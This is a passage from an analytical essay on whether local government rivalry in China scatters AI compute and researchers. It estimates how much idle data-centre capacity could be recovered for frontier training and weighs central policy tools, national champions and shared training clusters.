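| Share fit for frontier training | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| **Recoverable compute** | **7,000** | **63,000** | **394,000** |

For compute inside China, the low figure is ChinaTalk's estimate, the middle one is converted from the ministry's September total, and the high one is the sum of the top ends of ChinaTalk's ranges. The middle figure for local centres comes from Guo's breakdown of the market by owner, and the low and high figures are ten percentage points below and above it. The idle shares follow from Guo's estimates for state-owned and western centres.

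Nobody has measured what share of the idle compute is fit for frontier training, and this share affects the result more than anything else. The middle value is only 15 percent because, according to Guo, most of the idle chips are brands that developers avoid. The high value would be right only if half of the idle compute came from good chips that could have gone into large clusters instead.

The middle estimate may still be too high. CAICT counted 2.4 billion unused chip-hours in 2025, which corresponds to about 274,000 chips idle all year. If those chips were on average as fast as Huawei's older 910B, they equaled about 92,000 H100s, and 15 percent of that is only 14,000. But CAICT's count probably leaves out many chips, and China's capacity grew by more than 60 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

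The recoverable compute, 63,000 H100-equivalents, is about three-quarters of Horinger's and less than 6 percent of Colossus 2's. Together, Horinger and the recoverable compute would equal about 13 percent of Colossus 2. Even the high estimate, which requires all four inputs to be at their upper limits, is only about a third of Colossus 2. Idle local compute therefore can't account for most of the gap with the largest American sites.

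The 63,000 chips could still matter a great deal to one developer. If a company with as much compute as Horinger received them all, its compute would rise by 78 percent, equivalent to about four months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. If eight companies of that size shared the chips equally, each would gain less than three weeks of progress. Closing local centres would therefore do little for the frontier unless somebody also concentrated the freed chips.

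The leading developers also miss out on the chips that local centres are using. In the middle case, these amount to another 228,000 H100-equivalents, and they are probably the centres' better chips. A critic can reasonably argue that some of them are running tourism websites or government chatbots when they could be training frontier models. If the leading developers had obtained all of these chips as well as the recoverable idle ones, they would have had about 290,000 more H100-equivalents, a quarter of Colossus 2's computing power.

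That is too much to attribute to local rivalry, because the local centres' current customers would still need computing power. If Lichuan had no centre, its satellite company and tourism businesses might have rented from Alibaba's cloud and used chips there. Some of the centres' customers are already AI developers. The true loss is probably between 63,000 and 290,000 if good chips are as scarce as Huawei's order book suggests, and below 63,000 if most of the local chips are as unsuitable as their low use implies.

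### Divided compute in the United States

Defenders of local rivalry can point out that American AI is doing well even though compute in the United States is also divided among several owners. Google, the largest, has about a quarter of the world's compute, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle also have large shares. OpenAI and Anthropic own little and rent from several of these companies.

This is a good argument against putting all of China's chips in one place, but it doesn't show that China can divide them as freely as the United States without harm. An American developer can rent several hundred thousand H100-equivalents and leave plenty for its competitors. If China's eight leading developers shared the country's entire 2.8 million equally, each would have 350,000 and no one else would have any. The same degree of division therefore leaves Chinese companies much closer to the point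 where they can't run enough large experiments.

Rivalry among companies also divides China's compute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each want their own clusters, and together they probably divide far more of the country's usable compute than county governments do.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models do not trail the best closed models by a long way, which suggests that scattered compute is not doing serious damage. On 3 December Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, used test scores compiled by the company Artificial Analysis to calculate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

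The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the best models on each side is wider than public comparisons suggest.

A three-month lag is surprisingly short given the difference in hardware. At the sixfold rate, a developer with a fourteenth of its competitor's compute would be about eighteen months behind. The gap is smaller partly because no American company devotes all of Colossus 2 to training one model, and some of the year's best models needed much less. Chinese developers have also rented good chips abroad and learned from published research. They may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In July a White House official accused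 Moonshot of using Anthropic's models in this way to train its Kimi K3 model.

All of these would shorten the lag whether or not local governments wasted chips, so a short lag is poor evidence that the waste is harmless. With more compute, Chinese developers might be level with American ones, or ahead. The estimate above makes this plausible, because four months of progress for one well-placed developer is slightly more than the lag that Raschka measured. The short lag also does not show that local rivalry helped, because the models that produced it came from a few companies whose best chips were largely outside the cities' control.

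The lag also reflects conditions before the new American rule. If Washington enforces it strictly, Chinese developers will have to do much more of their training at home on Huawei's Ascend chips. Those in local centres would then be more valuable to them, and the share fit for frontier training would rise. If that share were 30 percent instead of 15, the middle estimate of recoverable compute would double to about 127,000 H100-equivalents, more than one and a half times Horinger's.

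## Whether local rivalry disperses researchers

A city must persuade researchers to come, and unlike the chips it buys, they can leave. Critics of local rivalry think that cash, housing and residence permits nonetheless draw scarce researchers to places where they can't do frontier work.

A small number of researchers matter most to frontier AI. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, of whom 31 worked on all seven. Losing half of those 31 to another city would seriously harm DeepSeek, whereas a city that hired a thousand programmers to adapt finished models for factories would barely affect China's frontier models.

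### Where the researchers work

Beijing has more than 40 percent of China's top AI talent, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025), which doesn't define "top" or give shares for other cities.

The China AI Atlas is a better guide to the frontier teams. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) introduced this online resource on Chinese model developers and their staff in May. Its *Lab directory* covers the eight leading developers and lists 51 people there whom the editors thought important enough to profile.

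| City | Leading developers | People profiled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 3 | 18 | 35% |
| Hangzhou | 2 | 15 | 29% |
| Shanghai | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Shenzhen | 1 | 9 | 18% |

Adding Xiaomi and Meituan, two Beijing companies that also train large models, would raise Beijing's share to 43 percent. The shares are rough because they count everyone as working at their company's headquarters. For instance, ByteDance also has model researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and DeepSeek has an office in Beijing.

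The atlas's editors started with the companies, so it can't show how many good researchers work elsewhere. Rankings of scholars start with individuals, but have other problems. AMiner's *Analysis Report Of The World's Most Influential AI Scholar (AI 2000)* (2022) describes the AI 2000 list, which names the 100 most influential scholars of the past decade in each of 20 fields. In a briefing for a Shanghai government research centre, 赵, 胡 and 刘 (2024) used AMiner's data to identify 15 top scholars in Shanghai, and judged that Beijing was well ahead.

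One of the 15 had died, according to the briefing. Another, Yang Zhilin, was by then running Moonshot in Beijing, but he was listed under Shanghai because he also had a post at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. A city that offers second posts to people like Yang can improve its statistics without anyone moving there.

Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* provides more recent data, counting authors' affiliations at one of the main AI conferences. Of the 2,900 entries for the five mainland universities with the most, about half belong to Tsinghua and Peking universities in Beijing. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has 18 percent. Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, a city with no leading developer, have 16 percent each.

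Academic research is spread more widely than frontier development. AI World's *Mapping China’s AI landscape 2023-2025* (2026) ranks Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing, Xi'an and Guangzhou as the top five cities for AI research output in 2025. Three of these have no leading developer, while Hangzhou and Shenzhen, which have three leading developers between them, aren't on the list. Local rivalry over AI explains little of this. The university in Hefei moved there from Beijing in 1970, and Nanjing and Xi'an were university cities long before local governments began offering computing vouchers.

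Ordinary AI jobs follow a different pattern. The recruitment company Zhaopin found that China's 19 or so largest and richest cities had 65 percent of AI hiring demand in the first half of 2026, according to a report carried by Webull (2026). Another recruiter, Liepin, found that Shanghai had overtaken Beijing as AI workers' preferred destination and that many were moving to manufacturing hubs. But Caixin's *Shanghai Eclipses Beijing as China’s AI Talent Flocks to Manufacturing Hubs* (2026) attributes the shift to demand for hardware engineers and liberal arts graduates, so the shift has little bearing on the teams that train frontier models.

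### Residence permits, pay and existing teams

Cities try to attract one another's graduates. In 2018 Shanghai began offering residence rights to new graduates of Tsinghua and Peking universities who had only a bachelor's degree. Beijing, which limits its population, later eased its rules for graduates of leading universities, including those in Shanghai. Residence rights make it easier for a family to buy a home and get a school place, so they may well influence where young graduates settle.

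City cash bonuses probably matter less for this group. Hangzhou pays new arrivals with a recent doctorate 100,000 yuan. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised research posts at up to 110,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, so the city's bonus is worth less than one month of DeepSeek's top advertised salary. The bonus could sway a graduate with two similar offers, but it is unlikely to draw anyone away from a frontier team.

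Other researchers, and the chips and money that follow them, do the most to keep researchers in one place. Tech Buzz China found 27 connections between Tsinghua and the people in its atlas, more than for the next three universities combined. *Dense ecosystem sees Beijing emerge as China's AI capital* (Cheng, 2026) describes students, founders and investors meeting in the same few streets of Wudaokou, near the big Beijing universities. The article is a flattering portrait from a state newspaper, but investment figures are consistent with it. AI companies in Beijing raised $4.4 billion in 2025, four times as much as those in Shanghai.

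All the moves in the atlas are to strong employers. Luo Fuli, who helped build DeepSeek's V2 model in Hangzhou, now runs Xiaomi's model team in Beijing. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist. An atlas of leading companies would miss a researcher who left for a provincial institute, so these cases can't rule out such departures. DeepSeek's core team seems to have stayed together, though. Johnston and Zegart found as many people listed as authors on all seven of its papers this year as on all five a year earlier.

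StepFun is the closest example of local rivalry moving a frontier team. Its founder, Jiang Daxin, and several colleagues came from Microsoft's research operation in Beijing and set up the company in Shanghai, whose state funds later invested in it. It isn't clear whether they chose Shanghai because of its support. If so, the city drew people away from Beijing, China's densest AI cluster, but it also gained a team that could train strong models.

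### What talent programmes achieve

Most good studies of talent programmes look at people who move to China from abroad. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang (2023) examined Young Thousand Talents, a national programme that offered early-career scientists overseas a post and generous research funding. Those who came published more as heads of their own groups than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. The most accomplished candidates tended to turn the offer down.

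The finding partly supports both sides. Money can attract good researchers, and they do more when it also pays for a team. A city that offers only a bonus and a flat is unlikely to get the same result.

Talent programmes also take credit for people who would have come anyway. *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) drew its comparison group for award winners from 103,698 scientists who had moved to Chinese institutions since 2000 without such an award. The number of people a city has rewarded is therefore very weak evidence of how many it attracted.

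Evidence from within China suggests that support tends to favour places that are already strong. Chen, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Synergy effect of talent policies on corporate innovation*, found that talent policies increased innovation at listed companies between 2007 and 2020, and that the effect of combining several kinds of policy depended on how much talent a place already had. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence or dispersion?*, used data on 275 cities to study a national scheme that named some of them innovation pilots. The pilots became more innovative and more like one another, but in the short term the scheme slowed the other cities' catch-up. That is closer to concentration in a larger group of favoured cities than to an even spread.

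None of these studies tracks AI researchers' moves between Chinese cities, so they don't directly test whether local rivalry disperses them. They cover scientists in general or companies of all kinds, and most predate the competition over large models.

### Three locally backed institutes

Local governments have also founded research institutes. These might disperse researchers more than any bonus does, because they offer a salary, chips and colleagues. The three best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou.

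The Beijing academy has the best record of training people who later became important in the field. Its WuDao project gave founders of both Zhipu and Moonshot early practice with large models. By January 2022 Zhipu was describing a platform called WuDao++ as its own, so some of the project's work evidently also passed to the company.

The academy also brought people together without requiring them to move. According to LabIndex, an online directory of AI laboratories, it supports about 300 researchers through a scholars' programme, and its founding members included ByteDance, Baidu, Xiaomi and Meituan. Many of the scholars kept their posts at nearby universities. People could also learn about large models elsewhere. GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs* lists two other models from the same period, PanGu-α from Huawei and Yuan 1.0 from the server maker Inspur.

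Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, overlaps with the academy much more than Zhejiang Lab does. In June 2023 the two institutes announced general language models, InternLM in Shanghai and Aquila in Beijing, within days of each other. Both also built platforms for testing other people's models. Neither language model became one of the country's strongest, so the two projects duplicated effort, and local governments paid for much of it. The testing platforms were probably less wasteful, because developers benefit from a second evaluation.

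The Shanghai laboratory did draw two of the scholars in the Shanghai briefing, Qiao Yu and Dong Chao, from a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. Both specialise in computer vision, and both cities have a leading developer, so the moves probably set back frontier language models only slightly.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's effect on companies in Shanghai may be larger. Its recruitment notice for 2026 graduates advertises more than 100 posts, including work on large models, reinforcement learning and the software for training on big clusters. MiniMax and StepFun need people with the same skills. None of the founders of the eight leading developers came from the laboratory, and it is unclear how many of its junior staff have joined those companies. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* reports that in 2023 the laboratory was leading Huawei,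 Alibaba and four other companies in drafting national standards for large models, a public role that a company would find awkward.

The province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba set up Zhejiang Lab, the oldest of the three, in 2017, according to American Affairs, which treats it as a bridge between research and business. It has since worked mainly on scientific computing, including satellites that process data in orbit. Its language model for geologists, GeoGPT, builds on models that others had trained. The lab therefore duplicated little of what the other two did, but it hasn't been an obvious source of frontier researchers either. Its best-known recruit, Wang Jian, came to it from industry, where he had founded Alibaba's cloud business, and became its director.

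### Rival companies and distant cities

A stronger team may miss out on researchers because company rivalry has led them to work for a nearby competitor, or because a local government has drawn them to a place with no capable team.

The atlas shows that researchers are often divided among companies within the same city. Its 51 people form 330 possible pairs in which both work for companies based in the same city. In 179 of those pairs, or 54 percent, the two work for different companies. Beijing alone has three leading developers whose staff can easily meet but can't share unpublished results with one another.

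The data show little sign that local rivalry draws researchers away from the leading developers. Many capable researchers live far from those developers, at universities such as Hefei's, but most were there already. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another such city, with strong universities, some 2,000 research and high-tech companies, and its own general AI projects. Wuhan expected to have 30 exaflops of computing capacity by 2025. Some of its researchers might have joined ByteDance or DeepSeek if the city had offered them less, but nobody has measured how many.

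The formula used earlier to compare large and small teams, in which progress is proportional to the number of researchers to the power 0.55, gives a rough estimate of how much dispersal slows progress. Cities without a leading developer might hold 16 to 40 percent of China's good AI researchers. The low figure comes from the count of five universities, and the high one allows for Nanjing, Xi'an, Guangzhou and other cities. If none of these researchers contributed to frontier work, progress would be 9 to 24 percent slower. If local rewards keep one in ten of them out of frontier work, which is only a guess, local rivalry slows progress by about 1 to 2 percent.

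By the same formula, a team with a third of Beijing's frontier researchers would progress 45 percent more slowly than a merged team with the same chips. This overstates the loss from company rivalry, because three teams can try three approaches, read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Even if those benefits offset nine-tenths of the loss, the remainder would be more than twice the loss from local rivalry. But the comparison depends heavily on the guess of one in ten. The formula also treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it would be a poor guide if the few people a provincial city attracted included someone like Yang Zhilin.

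Distance may also matter less than the divide between universities and companies. Twelve of the 15 scholars in the Shanghai briefing were academics. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reports that fewer than 15 percent of AI researchers at Chinese universities have ties to industry, compared with 37 percent at Carnegie Mellon University. A professor at Fudan University, a few kilometres from MiniMax, might contribute no more to its models than a professor in Xi'an.

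China has lost far more researchers to other countries than local rivalry can plausibly have dispersed. In the 2022 edition of AI 2000, scholars of Chinese origin filled 628 of the 2,000 places. About 49 percent of them worked in the United States and 37 percent in China. The balance has since improved, and Tech Buzz China estimates that about 79 percent of China-trained AI PhDs stay in the country. If that rate holds for the 605 or so who graduated in 2025, roughly 127 will go abroad, about four times the size of DeepSeek's core team.

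## Beijing's means of concentrating resources

Xi Jinping echoed the critics at a July 2025 meeting on urban development, complaining that local officials launching new projects kept choosing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, put the remark on its front page.

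Six weeks later, at a briefing on the AI Plus plan, planning commission official Zhang Kailin promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and said provinces should build on their own strengths, Fortune reported. In January 2026 Xi told officials at the Central Party School that "we must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

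Xi's question in July was mostly about the wider economy. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke*, a longer version of the Bloomberg report, links the question to falling prices and to an electric car industry that was using less than half its capacity. Zhang didn't specify which part of the AI industry had too much investment.

Xi had already told localities in March 2024 to avoid "industry bubbles", and around the same time the head of the National Data Administration urged them not to build computing infrastructure blindly, according to MERICS. Despite the warnings, all 31 provinces included AI and computing power in their plans for 2026 to 2030.

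### The tools and who controls them

The central government also has rules, money and public institutions to work with.

| Tool | Who controls it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-competition review, since August 2024 | Market regulator and its local offices | Government bodies that draft economic policies |
| Guidance on government investment funds, since January 2025 | State Council and planning commission | National and local government funds |
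| Limits on new data centres | Central planners | Cities whose existing centres stand half idle |
| National computing network | Planning commission, data administration and industry ministry | Mainly the hubs and the centres that connect to it |
| National AI fund, 60 billion yuan | Finance and industry ministries | Nobody, but provinces that want its money usually have to add their own |
| Chip procurement rules and informal guidance | Several central bodies | Mainly state-linked clouds and data centres |
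| The 2026–2030 plan | State Council and national legislature | All government bodies |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Guangdong province and Shenzhen, with national status | Nobody |

Most of these tools apply to governments and state-linked organisations. The private companies that train most of China's strongest models feel them only indirectly.

### Rules for local governments

Under the fair-competition rules, officials drafting a policy must first check whether it distorts the market. KrASIA explains that they may not give particular companies tax breaks, subsidies or special rewards unless national law authorizes it. A strict reading would rule out many of the offers cities make to AI companies. But the rules make an exception for measures that promote technological progress, and local governments largely review their own policies. Shenzhen announced its 500-million-yuan voucher scheme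 four months after the rules took effect.

In January 2025, the State Council told local governments not to set up government funds solely to attract business investment. It also encouraged funds to relax or drop requirements to invest locally, and told counties to get approval from higher authorities before starting new funds. In January 2026, the planning commission and three ministries added rules on which fields the funds should favour.

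These changes could reduce fragmentation, but old practices persist. In June 2026 the vacuum cleaner maker Dreame was still obliged to invest in 17 places, though some of these deals may predate the guidance. The guidance also calls for longer review periods and more tolerance of failed investments. That should help fund managers who want to back a research laboratory with no product, but it could equally help those who want to avoid admitting that a company has failed.

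The limits on new data centres address idle chips most directly, but they have not visibly slowed construction. China's AI computing capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026. However, the rules are meant to change where companies build, and total capacity doesn't measure that well. The number of projects refused would be a better test, but the planners haven't published it.

### A national network for computing power

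The national computing network is meant to let customers use idle capacity wherever it is. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, compares it to the electricity grid, where users don't need to know which power station supplies them. In April 2026 the central leadership made it one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water, power and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

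The network is partly a remedy for local rivalry. Guiyang Daily describes how regions that built computing capacity for themselves created "computing islands" with different standards. It also reported from the network's core node in Zhengzhou, which has tens of thousands of Chinese accelerator cards. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at a company involved, said that scheduling work across centres had raised use from below 50 percent to full capacity. He has an interest in the network's success, and it isn't clear which measure of use he meant.

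In September the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the network also had more than 70 transmission links and 17 approved regional nodes. Monitoring should make it harder for a city to hide an empty computing centre. But the ministry has announced no power to take idle chips from their owners and assign them to others.

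Frontier developers are also not the main intended customers. The national service platform has more than 10,000 business users, and officials talk of "computing supermarkets" for small and medium-sized companies. This could put many local chips to good use without producing a single large training cluster.

A much larger programme may follow. In June, Bloomberg reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about two trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on linked computing hubs (relayed in The Business Times, *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out*, 2026). China Mobile and China Telecom, both owned by the central government, would run most of the centres, according to Zerkalo.az's *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров* (2026). That would move control from localities to two national companies, though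 provinces would presumably compete to host the sites.

Two trillion yuan over five years averages 400 billion a year, less than the 680 billion or so that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together are expected to invest this year. Private companies would therefore probably still decide where most of the best chips go.

The industry ministry is targeting 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by the end of 2030. To get there from September's total of 2,592, capacity must grow about 37 percent a year. At the past year's rate of 146 percent, China would reach the target in about 18 months. A target this easy to reach gives local governments little guidance on when to stop building.

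### Which chips, and for whom

Central officials have intervened more forcefully in the choice of chips. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that move state-linked clouds and data centres away from Nvidia and guarantee Chinese chipmakers a minimum of demand. According to Tom's Hardware, officials also shunned Nvidia's H200 after Washington relaxed its ban. Private companies still buy from Nvidia when they can, and placed large orders in October.

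These policies determine which chips people buy but not which developers get them. The new American restrictions are pushing leading developers towards Huawei's Ascend chips, so a policy meant to support Chinese chipmakers could make local governments stronger competitors for the same chips.

The government has reportedly also given Huawei priority at SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips. This concentrates production on the best Chinese design, which should help every developer that uses it, but Huawei can still sell the finished chips to a county, a telecoms company or DeepSeek.

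### How national targets feed local rivalry

Central government officials warn against crowding into AI, but they also give provinces strong reasons to do it. The national AI fund is an example. American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get national money, and that their officials then need to show results. A province that stays out loses the national money, which may go to a neighbour instead.

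The fund's 60 billion yuan is a fifth of what ByteDance is expected to invest this year. But if matching requirements bring in much more provincial money, they could give the fund more influence over where local governments invest than its size suggests.

The five-year plan creates similar pressure. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that the plan binds government bodies across the country and that local governments must draw up arrangements to carry it out. Central money goes first to the tasks the plan names. These include better AI chips, the software to support them, and research on new model designs and algorithms, according to AI News (2026). The plan mentions AI more than fifty times, so a governor who took Xi's question literally and gave up on AI would find it hard to justify that decision.

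Provinces often turn a national goal into a number of their own:

- AI Plus sets a goal of 90 percent adoption by 2030 for new AI devices, agents and similar applications. Chongqing's plan aims for more than 90 percent.
- Liaoning, in the north-east, responded to AI Plus with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027, according to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*.
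- Anhui's AI plan explicitly gives regional competition as a reason to invest, as Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, points out.

Together, such targets can far exceed what the central government wanted. Free Malaysia Today reports that 26 provinces set 2025 energy storage goals totaling more than double the national target. Overshooting may do little harm when the targets are for AI adoption, since Chongqing's use of AI doesn't prevent Liaoning from using it. But when provinces aim for a number of chips, some of the chips each one obtains are chips the others could have used.

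### The new whole-nation system

Xi's preferred method for urgent technological problems is the "new whole-nation system", in which the state picks a goal and brings together the laboratories, companies and money to reach it. It is modelled on the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. The "new" refers to a bigger role for companies and markets. State planners did nearly everything in the original programme, but officials now try to steer companies that have their own customers and investors.

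In April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, Xi called for using this system to develop AI. Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), calls for concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software and for overall planning of computing infrastructure, and says companies should lead innovation. It doesn't call for a single national model or a merger of laboratories.

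Concentrating resources suits chips better than models. Chinese engineers know roughly what a good AI chip looks like because Nvidia already sells one, so the state can set a clear goal and coordinate the many suppliers needed to reach it. In AI research, nobody knows which idea will work next, so separate attempts are more valuable.

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is the clearest attempt to apply the whole-nation approach to AI models. It also reflects local ambition, since the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set it up in 2018. It provides companies and researchers with computing power and leads the China Computing Net, a system developed with Huawei to link computing centres that use different chips.

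MERICS reports that Peng Cheng's machines helped Huawei develop its PanGu language models. In 2021 the largest of these, PanGu-α, was trained on 2,048 Ascend chips. DeepSeek later trained V3 on the same number of chips, though much faster ones. Peng Cheng has since released its own model, PengCheng Mind. Neither PanGu-α nor PengCheng Mind put its makers among China's leading developers, but Peng Cheng gave engineers early experience of training on Chinese chips, which is becoming more useful as foreign chips get harder to obtain. Still, its record suggests that a public laboratory with plenty of chips won't necessarily produce a leading model.

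### No chosen developer so far

No published measure from 2026 assigns computing power to a named model developer or orders developers to merge. The field is growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry, including Xiaomi and Meituan, have joined the competition. Officials could have given private instructions, but a large transfer of chips to one company would be hard to keep secret.

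Investment is the closest Beijing comes to central selection. Jernite and colleagues write that the national AI fund has been a lead investor in model developers. Their notes mention Moonshot and DeepSeek, but the draft still lacks references for this. If they are right, the fund has backed two rivals instead of choosing between them.

Private money still seems to matter more. According to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026), DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with support from Tencent. That is more than the whole national AI fund.

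DeepSeek, however, has received unusual protection. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang province screened its potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. These measures may help keep a strong team together, but they could also deter researchers from joining if they want to travel or change jobs.

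### The case for one or two national champions

*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." It also notes that Chinese technology giants have doubled their AI spending to $139 billion. Supporters of concentration can point to Liang's remark, because China evidently has a lot of money for AI but one of its best research teams doesn't have enough.

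Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in 2024 that the race to build hundreds of models had spread computing power too thinly and delayed a top national model. He wanted the state to coordinate resources and form teams, as it had for the nuclear and satellite programme.

Chinese developers still duplicate a good deal of work. Jernite and colleagues count 15 Chinese organisations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four in the United States. The count leaves out models whose weights are secret, so it exaggerates the difference between the countries, but at least 15 Chinese teams have each paid to develop a very large model.

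Price competition makes it harder for AI companies to recover their costs. Lin reports that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and that DeepSeek made a 75 percent price cut permanent two years later. A national champion could charge more and spend the profit on research, but businesses that now get AI cheaply would have to pay those higher prices.

A champion would have difficulty getting enough chips. To match Colossus 2, it would need more than 40 percent of the AI compute inside China, and idle local centres could probably supply only a small part of that. Most of the rest would have to come from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which use their chips to serve customers and train their own models. Beijing would therefore have to override China's most successful technology companies, which is much harder than disciplining a few hundred counties.

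### The case against choosing

The state might well choose the wrong company. In 2023 it picked Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba to help Shanghai AI Laboratory draft national standards. Of the six, only Alibaba is among today's eight leading developers. Writing standards is a different job from building the best model, but the selection shows which companies officials considered important in the year that Liang founded DeepSeek.

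Nobody in government chose DeepSeek, which Singer and Sheehan describe as a small, unknown start-up. They think its success surprised China's leaders. If the government had set out to concentrate chips in 2023, it might have moved the 10,000 or so held by the Hangzhou hedge fund behind DeepSeek to a project that looked more important. The planning commission seems to have learned from this. At the briefing where Zhang warned against following the crowd, it also promised more support for private "dark horses".

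China's leading AI developer keeps changing, which weakens the argument that the state can now choose a champion by waiting for results instead of guessing. DeepSeek was the obvious choice in early 2025, but by December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights came from Moonshot. If Moonshot's chips had gone to DeepSeek, DeepSeek might have used them to stay ahead. Or Moonshot might simply have lacked the computing power to overtake it, leaving China with a weaker best model now.

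A champion would also be easier to damage. Washington could aim its restrictions at one company instead of eight, and one bad technical decision could set the country back a year. Domestic politics is a risk too. Singer and Sheehan find that China's leaders have tended to tighten control of technology companies when they felt confident about the country's progress. From 2020 they investigated several of the biggest and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. If the government did something similar to its only frontier developer, no rival could take over the work.

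### Shared infrastructure and competing laboratories

The central government could also leave the laboratories separate but have them share expensive equipment. Yu thinks China already does something like this. Under what Yu calls "managed pluralism", the state builds the power stations, data centres and networks, and companies compete to use them. Jernite and colleagues similarly conclude that Chinese policy assumes there will be many competitors.

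But China still lacks shared computing suited to frontier models. The national network mostly offers small customers a convenient way to rent chips, while a leading developer needs a large block of good chips for months. Zhengzhou's core node may have enough chips for that, if they are fast enough and well connected. The government could also prioritize a few very large clusters in its two-trillion-yuan plan.

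Three developers might take turns on such a cluster. Suppose it has 60,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. If the chips were permanently split equally, each developer would have 20,000, and a training run of 10^26 operations would take almost five months. Taking turns would give each developer all 60,000 for four months a year. The same run would then take about seven weeks, leaving another ten for reinforcement learning or a second attempt. This arrangement would require no additional chips and no mergers between developers.

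Taking turns on a shared cluster works better for large training runs than for everyday research. A team with a promising idea can't wait eight months for its next turn, so each developer would still need its own sizeable cluster. Companies may also hesitate to put their unreleased models and data on machines that a competitor will use next.

Someone would have to decide which developers get time on the cluster, which is a smaller version of the problem of choosing a champion, though the decision could be temporary. A panel could judge developers on their recent models and small-scale experiments, and reserve some time for newcomers. It would have to ignore developers' home provinces, which may be difficult if provinces have helped pay for the cluster.
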